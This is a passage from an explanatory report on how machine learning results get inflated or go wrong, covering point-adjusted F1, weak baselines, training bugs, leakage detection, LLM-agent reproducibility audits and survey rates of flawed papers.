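One possible cause of a reported root mean squared error (RMSE) below the mean absolute error (MAE) is a missing square root. Errors of 0.1 and 0.3 have an MAE of 0.20 and an RMSE of 0.22, but without the square root the code would report their mean squared error, 0.05.

### Point adjustment

Some scores mislead even though the code does what the paper describes. Time-series anomaly detection means finding unusual stretches in data such as sensor readings. Researchers label every point in the series as normal or anomalous, and many report an F1 score after point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags at least one of them.

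Xu and colleagues introduced the step in 2018. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives the rationale that one alert during an incident may be enough for an operator to react in time. But the detector gets credit for points it never flagged, while each false alarm still counts as only one point.

Take a series of 20,000 points with ten anomalous segments of 100 points each, and a detector that flags 1% of all points at random. On average it flags ten of the 1,000 anomalous points and 190 of the 19,000 normal ones. Its precision (the share of flagged points that are anomalous) is 10/200, or 0.05, and its recall (the share of anomalous points that it flags) is 0.01. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

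F1 = 2 × 0.05 × 0.01 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.02.

With point adjustment, the detector needs only one hit per segment. It misses all 100 points of a segment with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, so it hits a segment with probability 0.634. On average, 634 anomalous points now count as detected, and the 190 false alarms stay the same. Recall rises to 0.634 and precision to 634/824, or 0.77, so

F1 = 2 × 0.77 × 0.634 / (0.77 + 0.634) ≈ 0.70.

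The random detector still does not use the data. A second detector that finds five of the ten segments completely, misses the other five, and raises 125 false alarms would get an F1 of 0.62 with or without the adjustment. Point adjustment therefore ranks random guessing above a detector that works.

The inflation depends on segment length. In the table, the number of anomalous points stays at 1,000, the random detector is the same, and all counts are averages.

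| Anomalous segments | F1 without adjustment | F1 with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 segments of one point | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50 segments of 20 points | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 10 segments of 100 points | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 2 segments of 500 points | 0.02 | 0.91 |

*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) derives general formulas for precision and recall under random scores. Kim and colleagues had shown in 2022 that the problem affects real benchmarks. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), they found that random scores had a higher adjusted F1 than the leading methods on most datasets, but the lowest F1 without adjustment.

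The flaw is in the protocol itself, so a correct implementation of the paper's description would produce the same inflated number. Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of its points. With K at 20, the random detector in the example would almost never meet that threshold, and its F1 would stay near 0.02.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score for cases where one warning per incident is enough. This score combines the share of segments detected with the ordinary precision over points. The random detector would get about 0.09, because its precision stays at 0.05.

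The newer metrics also have weaknesses. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested several of them with random detectors on six benchmarks. With a single run, a random detector rarely came close to the best real one under any of the metrics. Lyu then kept the best of several random runs and counted a metric as failing once random scores reached 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the series. Affiliation-F1, one of the replacements, failed at three runs, and metrics based on the AUROC failed at around nine to 11. Metrics based on precision and recall, and the K% rule, did not fail, with one exception. A metric that is sound for a single run can therefore still be easy to inflate through the selection described in the previous section.

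### Measuring the baseline

A paper's claim usually depends on the difference in score between a new method and a baseline, the older method or untrained model that it should improve on. An error that lowers the baseline's score exaggerates this difference just as much as one that raises the new method's score.

Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before training that was well below the figure in official releases or standardized evaluations. Possible causes include unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) and an output limit that was too short. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when measured correctly.

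The paper on random rewards by Shao and colleagues, one of the seven, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about 49% on MATH-500 before training, whereas three other groups measured 63.6%, 64.3% and 64.8%. Training with random rewards adds 21.4 points to the paper's baseline, bringing the model to about 70%. From a baseline of 64.3%, the gain is only about six points.

The smaller figure is also uncertain. A commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations*, the forum version of the critique, objected that better settings might also add 15 points to the trained model, which would leave the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should evaluate both models the same way, but as far as they knew, the trained models from the papers had not been released. Their critique shows that the evidence for the original gain is weak, but it doesn't establish the true gain.

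Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, because they found the faulty code and measured the effect of fixing it. The standard way to train a model for mathematical reasoning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). Several papers claimed that mixing the two stages works better, and they compared their methods with an SFT baseline.

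That baseline contained two bugs. The first was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch is too large for memory, the library splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient (the direction in which to change the model) for each, and adds them up. In one memory-saving mode, only the first micro-batch's gradient was used to update the model. With eight micro-batches per update, seven-eighths of the data would have had no effect.

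The second bug gave each micro-batch equal weight even if it contained fewer words, much like the plain average of unequal batches in forecasting. These bugs were in training code rather than in a metric, but they affected the comparison just as a wrongly measured baseline would.

| SFT baseline | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Gradient bug fixed | 53.4 |
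| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate implementation without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The last two rows agree, which is good evidence that the repaired baseline is correct. On a slightly different set of six mathematics benchmarks, the full two-stage method scored 57.0, while the best published score for a mixed method was 53.2.

Limozin and colleagues blame the weak result of SRFT, the mixed method that scored 53.2, on poorly chosen training settings rather than a bug. They took most of the competing scores from the original papers. The two mixed methods they reran scored below their published results, so their setup may differ from the original one, but the two-stage method beat both the rerun and the published scores.

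### Why errors that help a paper's claim may survive

Most of the errors above favoured the paper's own method, either by raising its score or by lowering the baseline. One explanation is that when researchers debug their code before publication, they tend to find the errors that make their method look worse. None of the works discussed here measured this directly.

Suppose the best published accuracy on a task is 82% and a team's new method has a true accuracy of 80%. If a bug lowers the measured accuracy by five points, the team sees 75%, suspects a mistake and searches the code. Even if the team never finds the bug, it is unlikely to publish 75% as an advance. A bug that adds five points produces the 85% the team hoped for, so the team has little reason to search.

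When researchers search harder for bugs that hurt their claim than for bugs that help it, the bugs they miss can mostly favour the claim. If there are 100 bugs of each kind, and researchers find 30% of the helpful ones and 80% of the harmful ones, they publish with 70 helpful bugs and 20 harmful ones. About 78% of the remaining bugs then favour the claim, although programmers made both kinds equally often.

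The DeepSpeed bug, which entered the library in September 2024, fits this argument well. Several papers used the baseline it weakened, even though the bug had a visible symptom: earlier papers reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the full prompt, and gave it a simpler one. Limozin and colleagues found that the model followed the full prompt without difficulty after correct fine-tuning. The earlier researchers had apparently attributed the problem to the model, and they had no strong reason to investigate a weak baseline further.

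The knowledge graph case is also consistent with the argument. Three of the six methods in the table used the tie-breaking rule that favours the model, and none used the opposite rule, which puts the correct entity last. But KBAT uses ConvKB as its final layer, so the three choices were probably not independent.

UB-GOLD is a counterexample, because its loading error probably lowered scores and its developers still missed it. The argument can still hold, because a benchmark's developers have less at stake in any one detector's score than the detector's inventors do. Low scores may also have looked normal, since Lu and Yan mention earlier work in which detectors scored below chance when researchers swapped the normal and anomalous classes.

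The known cases are a biased sample. Critics mostly investigate results that look surprisingly good, so they find more errors that raise scores. A fairer test would go through the version histories of many projects, record whether each bug raised or lowered the method's score, and compare bugs fixed before publication with those found afterwards.

Other errors remain because fixing them makes scores harder to compare with older ones. The forecasting project xPatch still discards the last test batch by default so that its results can be compared with published baselines. Its developers disclose this and point readers to separate results that include the batch.

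## How wrong results are found, and why many stay uncorrected

Readers can check a published score in several ways, depending on what the authors have released. Sometimes the tables alone prove that a number is wrong. If the code and data are available too, readers can rerun the analysis on data with no signal or look for the fault in the program.

### Arithmetic checks on published figures

A yes-or-no classifier produces four counts, which make up its confusion matrix: the positives it finds, the positives it misses, the false alarms, and the negatives it correctly leaves alone. Precision, recall and accuracy all come from these counts, so only some combinations of them are possible. If a share π of the cases are positive, recall is r and precision is q, then

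accuracy = 1 − π(1 − r) − πr(1 − q)/q,

where the two subtracted terms are the missed positives and the false alarms, each as a share of all cases.

Suppose a paper on predicting faulty software files reports that 10% of the files are faulty and that its classifier has a recall of 0.80, a precision of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.95. Among 1,000 files, the classifier finds 80 of the 100 faulty ones and misses 20. With a precision of 0.50, it must also have flagged 80 files that weren't faulty. That makes 100 mistakes and an accuracy of 0.90. The difference from 0.95 is too large to be due to rounding, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

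In 2019 Shepperd and colleagues ran checks of this kind on 49 papers about software defect prediction, which contained 2,456 results. They found demonstrable errors in 22 papers. Sixteen had inconsistent confusion matrices and seven had errors in significance testing, including one paper that had both.

The method needs no code, and it gives no false alarms as long as the reader has understood the paper's definitions. But it doesn't show which figure is wrong or whether the error matters, and Shepperd and colleagues accept that some of the errors may be trivial, such as copying mistakes. It also can't detect leakage, because a leaky pipeline produces real predictions whose counts are consistent with each other.

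### Negative controls

In a negative control, a researcher removes the signal from the data, usually by shuffling the labels among the cases, and then runs the analysis. A sound pipeline should then score no better than chance.

The result depends on how much of the pipeline the researcher reruns after shuffling. The textbook example has 50 samples and 5,000 features of pure noise. Choosing the best 100 features using all the samples gave a cross-validated accuracy of about 97%, although no classifier could beat 50% on new samples.

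| What the researcher repeats after shuffling | Accuracy on shuffled labels | What the researcher would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Only the comparison of stored predictions with the labels | About 50% | The 97% reflects a real signal |
| Training and cross-validation, with the 100 features already chosen | About 50% | The 97% reflects a real signal |
| Feature selection, training and cross-validation | About 97% | The pipeline leaks |

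Repeating the feature selection on the shuffled labels picks out 100 new noise features that fit them as well as the old features fitted the original labels. If the researcher reuses the old features instead, the score falls to chance because those features have no connection with the shuffled labels. This shortcut therefore misses the leak and appears to confirm the false result.

A single shuffled run is not enough with only 50 cases, because the standard error of a 50% accuracy is about seven percentage points. Researchers therefore shuffle many times and average the results.

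Korkmaz tested the quickest version, which repeats only the comparison with stored predictions, on 9,000 simulated datasets. This version can't distinguish a leak from a real signal, so its detection rates are meaningful only on datasets without a real signal. On those, it flagged three kinds of leak in 92% to 100% of cases, but it also flagged 7.8% of the clean pipelines instead of the intended 5%. On real data, which usually contain some signal, it would flag both sound and leaky pipelines.

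By default, Korkmaz's software retrains the model after every shuffle, which keeps false alarms close to the intended rate. Retraining still misses a leak in a column computed from the labels beforehand, such as a target encoding. After the shuffle, that column still contains averages of the old labels, so the researcher has to recompute it from the shuffled labels.

Rerunning the whole pipeline with shuffled labels still misses some leaks. If a model for predicting pneumonia receives a column of antibiotic prescriptions, shuffling the diagnoses breaks the link between the two, and the score falls to chance, as it would without a leak. The control also misses duplicates if the researcher shuffles row by row, because copies of a record then get unrelated labels. It can detect them if all copies of a record keep the same shuffled label. If 30% of the test items have copies in the training set,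 a model that memorises those and guesses the rest with 50% accuracy would then score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 65%, instead of the 50% expected by chance.

The score on shuffled labels also doesn't measure how much leakage inflated the original score. Selecting features on all the rows didn't raise the score on Sharma's breast cancer data, which had plenty of informative features. Shuffling the labels would make every feature uninformative, so chance correlations would determine which features were selected and probably raise the shuffled-label score above 50%.

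Researchers can also leave the labels unchanged and replace the inputs or predictions with something known to carry no information, which is a good test of evaluation code. A model that gives every answer the same score would have exposed the tie-breaking error in the knowledge graph benchmarks, just as random detectors exposed the weakness of point adjustment.

### Reading the code

Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors in the civil war prediction papers by tracing the test data through the code. Lu and Yan found the checkpoint selection problem in graph anomaly detection the same way. This method can reveal faults that aren't visible in the paper, but it takes an expert a long time and requires complete code.

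Static analysis automates part of this work by examining a program without running it. In outline, the analysis does three things:

1. It marks every table in the program with the rows it comes from.
2. It carries the marks through each operation. If the program scales the data using an average over all rows, for example, every scaled value gets the marks of all rows.
3. It compares the marks on the data used for training with those on the data used for testing, and issues a warning if they overlap.

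Roth cites work by Urban and colleagues (2025) in which an analysis that warns of data leaks had a precision of 93%, so about seven in 100 warnings were false. Precision doesn't measure how many leaks the analysis missed. Another tool, LeakageDetector, shows similar warnings in the programmer's code editor.

A warning from static analysis doesn't show that the leak matters. Scaling the data using all rows, including the test rows, triggers a warning even when there are thousands of rows and the leak hardly changes the score. Static analysis also covers only the program it receives. Two of the civil war papers inherited their leak with another team's imputed data, so their own code contained no trace of it. The analysis also can't tell whether a doctor would know a feature's value at the time of prediction.

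Once a reader suspects a particular fault, the most convincing test is to fix it and run both versions on the same splits. Korkmaz did this with gene-expression data from several studies and got an average AUROC of 0.79 with the leaky pipeline and 0.61 with the clean one, a difference of 0.18 (95% interval 0.172 to 0.186). The interval is narrow because it covers only the variation between 20 repeated splits of the same data, so it doesn't show how much the difference would vary on new patients.

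### Disclosure forms

Kapoor and Narayanan also proposed a model info sheet, on which researchers argue that their test data are separate from the training data, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population they make claims about. The sheet addresses every type of leakage in the taxonomy and gives reviewers specific statements to check.

REFORMS is a broader checklist of 32 items, developed by 19 researchers from fields including computer science, mathematics and biomedicine. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post by some of the checklist's developers, it is also meant to address errors of interpretation, such as claiming that a model is fit for clinical use when nobody has shown that it works outside the conditions of the original test.

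Both forms depend on what the authors know. The team with the skin disease model in the first section didn't know about the duplicates, so it would have stated in good faith that its training and test data were separate. A form helps such a team only if filling it in prompts someone to check for duplicates. The REFORMS developers write that a checklist is far from enough.

### Language models as auditors

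Language models could greatly reduce the effort of reading papers carefully. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full paper on gesture recognition for rescue drones. All six flagged its training and test sets as not independent.

That diagnosis is right, but the test covered a single paper, and the prompt was to determine whether the results were free of leakage. A model that reports leakage in every paper would have passed too. Suppose 20 of 100 papers have leakage, and a model flags all of them but also flags 30% of the 80 sound papers. Fewer than half of its 44 flags are then correct. Agreement between six models doesn't rule out such false alarms, because all six may treat the same things, such as an accuracy of 99%, as signs of leakage.

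In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested auditing agents on 1,149 papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They collected 7,553 problems that users of the papers' code had reported on the code-sharing website GitHub. An agent received a paper and a version of the code that still had the reported problem. It could read the code but not run it, had no internet access, and had to list the most likely obstacles to reproducing the paper. Another language model then compared the agent's first ten findings with the users' reports. The table gives the results for the 280 papers from ICLR 2026, except the false positive rate, which covers all the conferences.

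| Model | Reports matched exactly | Reports matched at least roughly | Papers with at least one rough match | False positive rate | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.4% | 58.1% | 89.7% | 3.5% | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 54.1% | 86.5% | 2.1% | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.3% | 53.1% | 89.0% | 2.8% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 13.4% | 43.4% | 82.1% | 1.4% | $0.22 |

The rates near 90% are based on lenient scoring. A rough match can mean that the agent named the right evaluation script but a different fault in it, and a paper needs only one such match to count. A human annotator checked 100 of the matches and found that 16 were not matches at all.

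The false positive rates are also less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues ran the agents on code in which the developers had fixed a reported problem, and counted a false positive only if the agent reported that same problem again. An agent that invented ten other problems would still have had a rate of zero. Better evidence comes from a manual check of the 18 problems that GPT-5.5 listed in three code repositories without any user reports. Of these, 14 were real, three were exaggerated and one was unfounded.

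User reports are a poor source of examples of wrong results that reproduce. People write to the developers when the code crashes or when they get a different number from the one in the paper. Someone who reruns a leaky pipeline and gets the published number sees no problem to report. Li and colleagues sorted the reports into early crashes, late crashes, wrong setups and wrong numbers, with no category for leakage. A high match rate with these reports is therefore hardly any evidence that an agent can detect leakage.

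### An audit with the authors involved

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, October 2026) describes an audit of 36 papers accepted by the conference STAI-X. Each paper's authors listed, for every table and figure, the script that produces it, the expected output, and any limits such as private data. An agent then had up to 30 minutes per result to run the code and compare its output with the paper. A second agent judged whether the authors needed to act, and human reviewers approved every request before the authors saw it.

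The audit covered 133 tables and figures and led to 20 requests to ten papers' authors. The agent failed to produce output for 85 of the results, but 68 of these failures required no action from the authors. Three of the 48 results that ran successfully did require action. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, including six where the agent had confirmed that the missing code was now there but had not reproduced the result.

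Most of the requests concerned missing material, as did most of the 89 findings that Li and colleagues sorted by hand. These were GPT-5.5's top-ranked findings for papers where it had not matched the only user report.

| Audit | Problems | Missing files, poor instructions or failed runs | Possible threats to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, findings sorted by hand | 89 | 86 (97%) | 3 (3%) |
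| Dong and colleagues, requests to authors | 20 | 17 (85%) | 3 (15%) |

The last column contains mismatches between the paper's protocol and the code, and requests labelled as code issues. It is an upper limit on problems that affect the score, because such a mismatch may not change it. The small shares don't mean that invalid results are rare, since both audits looked for obstacles to reproduction, not leakage.

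Dong and colleagues also tested how much the authors' statements influenced the agents. They audited the ten papers again, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents called for action in 68 of 117 judgements with the completed checklists and in 84 of 117 with the blank ones. Some of the extra calls for action probably came from misunderstandings that the authors' explanations would have prevented.

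But the explanations also hid at least one problem. The authors' instructions were to assemble one table from saved results, and all three agents with the checklist did only that. One agent without the checklist examined the underlying datasets and the code that had generated them. It reproduced the table but also found that this code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. Comparing the table's numbers alone would not have revealed this.

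The agents' judgements also varied between runs. Given the same papers and completed checklists, they called for action on 22, 25 and 21 of 39 results in three runs. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people at one event used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from another major conference. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 of them. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the reproduction had compared running times in different units, so the organisers withdrew their claim that the paper was wrong.

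### Why proven errors stay in the record

Poore and colleagues' cancer microbiome paper had over 600 citations when other researchers found its errors, and *Nature* took until 2024 to retract it. Journal editors can retract a flawed paper, but machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest of these have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper after acceptance. These conferences also offer no way to attach a correction, and nobody can make authors withdraw a paper. ICLR allows public comments, but these have little visibility and no independent expert checks them.

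Critics also get little credit. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a paper on a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher documented this only on Twitter, saying that the field would not value a publication about it. Critics who do write a paper may get reviewers who don't care about the criticised work, or who have ties to it.

Even an author's own doubts can be hard to find. A 2014 paper on Doc2Vec, a text-processing method, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal, because few peer-reviewed studies cover what happens to critiques after publication.

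Wrong scores last even longer when later papers copy them into their tables as baselines, because correcting the first paper does not change the copies. Suppose other researchers copy the 94% for the skin disease model, whose correct accuracy is 82%. A team with a clean evaluation and a better model gets 86% and appears to be eight points behind. To publish, it has to rerun the old model and convince reviewers that the published score is wrong. A team that uses the same duplicated data can beat 94% without having to dispute it, so the comparison favours methods evaluated with the same error.

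Researchers normally copy baseline results from earlier papers because rerunning every older method takes a lot of resources. Even Limozin and colleagues did so for most of their comparisons. Formulas also spread by copying. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published an equation for how far a language model's output shifts when one generates n answers and keeps the best. Several later studies relied on it, but other researchers have since shown that the supposedly exact value is only a loose upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has re-examined the studies that used it.

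### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS and the other large conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive, and important to the field. Researchers whose paper is criticised would take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion.

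Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections to their proposed track. One is that the main tracks already publish important critiques. A 2021 paper won an award for showing that many apparent advances in reinforcement learning were not improvements. They reply that it appeared only after the field had spent years building on the earlier claims. Another objection is that the track could attract petty or hostile submissions, which the review criteria and the original authors' right to respond are meant to prevent.

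The remaining objection is that refutations can be wrong too. Critics of a method for making image recognition harder to fool had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict review with several rounds of discussion, but this is an incomplete answer because they also argue that conferences have too few qualified reviewers. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. The new track would need reviewers from the same pool, and checking a refutation properly means understanding two papers. The track's focus on influential work would limit submissions, but would leave errors in less prominent papers uncorrected.

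NeurIPS has since adopted part of the idea. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has invited researchers to reproduce published results since 2018, becomes an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes this as the challenge's first dedicated home inside a major machine learning conference, and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* calls the track an experiment. The call covers whether published claims generalise as well as whether they reproduce, so it leaves room for critiques of results that rerun perfectly.

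Smaller conferences already have such tracks, but their scope can be narrow. RecSys' *First Call for Reproducibility Papers*, for a 2026 conference on recommender systems, invites authors to test earlier work on other datasets or against other baselines. The track no longer accepts papers whose main contribution is methodological. Those have to compete with ordinary research papers in the main track.

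## How often published results are affected

The best-known figures for how many papers data leakage affects come from Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of ML-based science. In their 2023 paper, they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They kept adding to the list, and the May 2024 version lists 648 papers in 30 fields.

They looked for errors themselves only in 12 papers on civil war. They collected 41 publications, including their own, in which researchers report leakage in earlier work, and added up the number of affected papers from each to get 648. A paper criticised in two of these publications would therefore count twice.

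The 648 is a count of affected papers. It leaves out the papers that reviewers examined and found sound, so it doesn't show how common leakage is. It will grow as long as people publish reviews, even if leakage becomes rarer. One review of legal papers accounts for 156 of the 648.

For 21 of the 41 reviews, the list gives only the number of affected papers. These counts add up to 88, and seven of the reviews have just one affected paper each. For the other 20 reviews, the list also gives the number of papers examined, so the rate of affected papers can be calculated.

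| Field and year of review | Papers examined | Papers with leakage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations, 2001 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Satellite imaging, 2019 | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Medicine, 2021 | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Molecular biology, 2022 | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| Molecular biology, 2012 | 59 | 42 | 71% |
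| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 | 68% |
| Genomics, 2022 | 41 | 23 | 56% |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Tractography (mapping nerve fibres in the brain), 2019 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Medicine, 2023 | 65 | 27 | 42% |
| Medicine, 2012 | 71 | 27 | 38% |
| Political science, 2023 | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| IT operations, 2021 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Medicine, 2024 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
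| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |
| All 20 reviews | 1,014 | 560 | 55% |

The median of the 20 rates is also about 55%. Without the legal papers, the total falls to 404 of 843, or 48%.

The rates differ far more than chance would explain, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The 55% is therefore less certain than it would be if the 1,014 papers were a random sample from one population, which would give a margin of error of about three points. The two radiology reviews found rates of 26% and 78%, but they examined different papers and looked for different faults. The 2022 review counted feature selection and other preprocessing on the full dataset, as well as illegitimate features, none of which is among the faults listed for the 2021 review.

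### Why the 55% does not apply to machine learning as a whole

Kapoor and Narayanan list only reviews that found errors, so a review of 50 sound papers would not be on their list. Researchers are also more likely to spend months reviewing a field if they already suspect problems in it. Suppose leakage affects 10% of papers in each of 50 fields and 60% in each of another 50, for an average of 35%. If researchers review ten of the sounder fields and 40 of the others, with equally many papers from each, they will find leakage in 50% of the papers they read.

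Kapoor and Narayanan's survey covers ML-based science, which they distinguish from research that develops new machine learning methods. Most papers at NeurIPS or ICML are about new methods.

About 69% of the 1,014 papers are medical or biological. The rate among these is 47%, so they don't explain why the overall rate is so high, but their datasets often have few patients and several records per patient, which makes some leaks more likely and more harmful. The three reviews closest to computer science (software engineering, IT operations and computer security) found problems in 36 of 97 papers, or 37%.

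The typical faults probably differ too. Thirteen of the 41 reviews report papers with no separate test set, a fault that should be less common in methods research, where many benchmarks come with a fixed split. But the survey's taxonomy doesn't include choosing a checkpoint by its test score, which Lu and Yan found in eight of 14 code bases for graph anomaly detection. The rate for methods papers could therefore be lower or higher than 55%, depending on which faults one counts.

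A paper also counts as affected whether the leak added 20 points to its score or none. Scaling the features on all rows hardly changed the AUROC in Roth and Sharma's experiments, whereas correcting imputation that had used the outcome overturned the main findings of three civil war papers. Some papers, such as those on models that sort finished court judgments, are affected only under one reading of their claim. The share of papers whose conclusions would change is therefore probably smaller than the share with leakage, but the table can't show by how much.

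### Notebooks and software defect prediction

In 2022 Yang and colleagues ran a static analysis on more than 100,000 public notebooks, which are files that combine code with its output, and reported that leakage was pervasive. They did not start from notebooks that somebody had already criticised, so their result suggests that leakage is an ordinary programming mistake and not one confined to a few fields. But many public notebooks are course exercises or personal experiments that nobody reviewed, so their rate of leakage can't be taken as the rate for published papers. A warning from the analysis also doesn't show that the leak changed the score, as the previous section explained.

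In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of published papers on defect prediction, which uses machine learning to find the parts of a program that are likely to contain bugs. A search of the Scopus database for 2019 to 2023 returned 7,375 documents, many of them irrelevant. Destefanis and colleagues went through these in random order until they had 20 suitable papers from each year. One extra paper, which they had used for training, brought the sample to 101. They looked at 469 documents to find these papers, which suggests that the database contains about 1,585 relevant ones.

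They checked each paper for nine issues and found 427 instances, with a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none. With a random sample of this size, one can be fairly confident that at least 94% of papers in the field have one or more of the issues.

Five of the nine issues concern the design and conduct of the experiment, such as testing a model only on its training data, and the other four concern reporting. A paper with a sound evaluation can therefore have an issue because it leaves out information, so the share of wrong scores may be lower than 94%. Omissions are still a problem, because almost half the papers gave so little information that reproducing them would be difficult. Destefanis and colleagues found this by scoring the papers on 27 yes-or-no questions about whether readers could identify and obtain the data, tools and results.

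In software engineering, the share of papers found to be faulty depends heavily on what counts as a fault. The review in Kapoor and Narayanan's list found temporal leakage in 19% of 58 papers. The earlier audit of defect prediction by Shepperd and colleagues found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 (45%), and the new audit found at least one issue in 99%. The reviews also covered different sets of papers, which may explain part of the difference.

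Arithmetic checks on published figures give a rate that is easier to interpret, because an inconsistency proves that something is wrong. An audit by Fazekas and Kovács, cited by Destefanis and colleagues, found inconsistent performance figures in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing. This rate covers only reporting errors, because arithmetic checks can't detect leakage.

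### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions event

The coding-agent event from the previous section was a much larger test of papers on machine learning methods. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and datasets, organised it for papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* gives the dates as 15 July to 2 August 2026. Participants published logbooks of their experiments, and an automated judge gave a verdict on each claim.

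According to Abid, the participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. At least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers, or 12%, reproduced in full. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, or about 510.

The 23% includes disagreements as well as failures. If all 242 papers with conflicting results are among the 510, only about 270 papers, or 12%, had a falsified claim and no conflicting results. Further checks also showed that some of the falsifications were wrong.

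A claim could fail for many reasons besides leakage or a bug in the paper's code. Agents often ran smaller experiments than the original ones. One project studied a method for matching ground-level photographs with aerial views. According to its summary on Hugging Face, a claimed 18% for R@1, the share of searches whose first result is correct, "does not reproduce at reduced scale". A model trained on less data or for less time usually does worse, so this result does not show that the original figure was wrong.

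Small tests can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, Ighomena tested one claim on five mathematics problems, got four right (80%), and described the result as consistent with the paper. The 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 28% to 99%, so the test, which Ighomena labelled as toy scale, could hardly have contradicted any plausible claim.

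Many papers had no usable code, but Hugging Face told agents in the instructions in *Reproducing ICML 2026* to attempt a reproduction anyway. An agent then had to write its own version of the method and guess any settings missing from the paper, so a result lower than the published one may come from a bad guess. Participants could also replace a paper's language model with a similar open one if the model was not the paper's contribution, and Hugging Face counted this as a full reproduction. The substitute could score lower even if the published number was correct for the original model.

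The scoring may have encouraged mistaken falsifications. A participant received two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a toy-scale reproduction, and none for an inconclusive result. Equal points for both outcomes sensibly removed the incentive to confirm everything. But a participant who couldn't obtain a published number, perhaps because of a bug in the new code, scored more by declaring the claim false than by reporting an inconclusive result. The automated judge had to catch such cases, as did the organisers when they checked the winners.

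The number of claims matters as well. Abid counts 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper. Suppose every claim were true, and agents wrongly rejected 1.6% of them at random. The share of papers with at least one rejected claim would then be

1 − 0.984¹⁶ ≈ 0.23,

which is the share that the event reported. The real error rate is unknown, and errors within a paper probably cluster, which would lower the share. Still, a small error rate per claim can produce a large one per paper.

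Wrong scores can also go undetected. An agent that reran a leaky pipeline with the original code and got the published number would count the claim as verified, so the 266 papers that reproduced in full may include some with wrong scores. The rate of failed claims is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of wrong results.

The faults that people confirmed show how varied the failures were. Abid lists four:

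- a theorem about robustness that had a flaw;
- experiments that ended too early to reveal counterexamples;
- a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the theory;
- an evaluation that padding tokens had distorted.

Only the last, counting padding tokens toward accuracy, is clearly an error in computing a score. Padding tokens are filler added so that all texts in a batch have the same length. If a text has 60 real tokens and 40 padding tokens, and the model gets half of the real ones and all of the padding right, counting both kinds gives an accuracy of 70% instead of 50%. Abid adds that some authors have confirmed findings about their papers and started to correct the papers.

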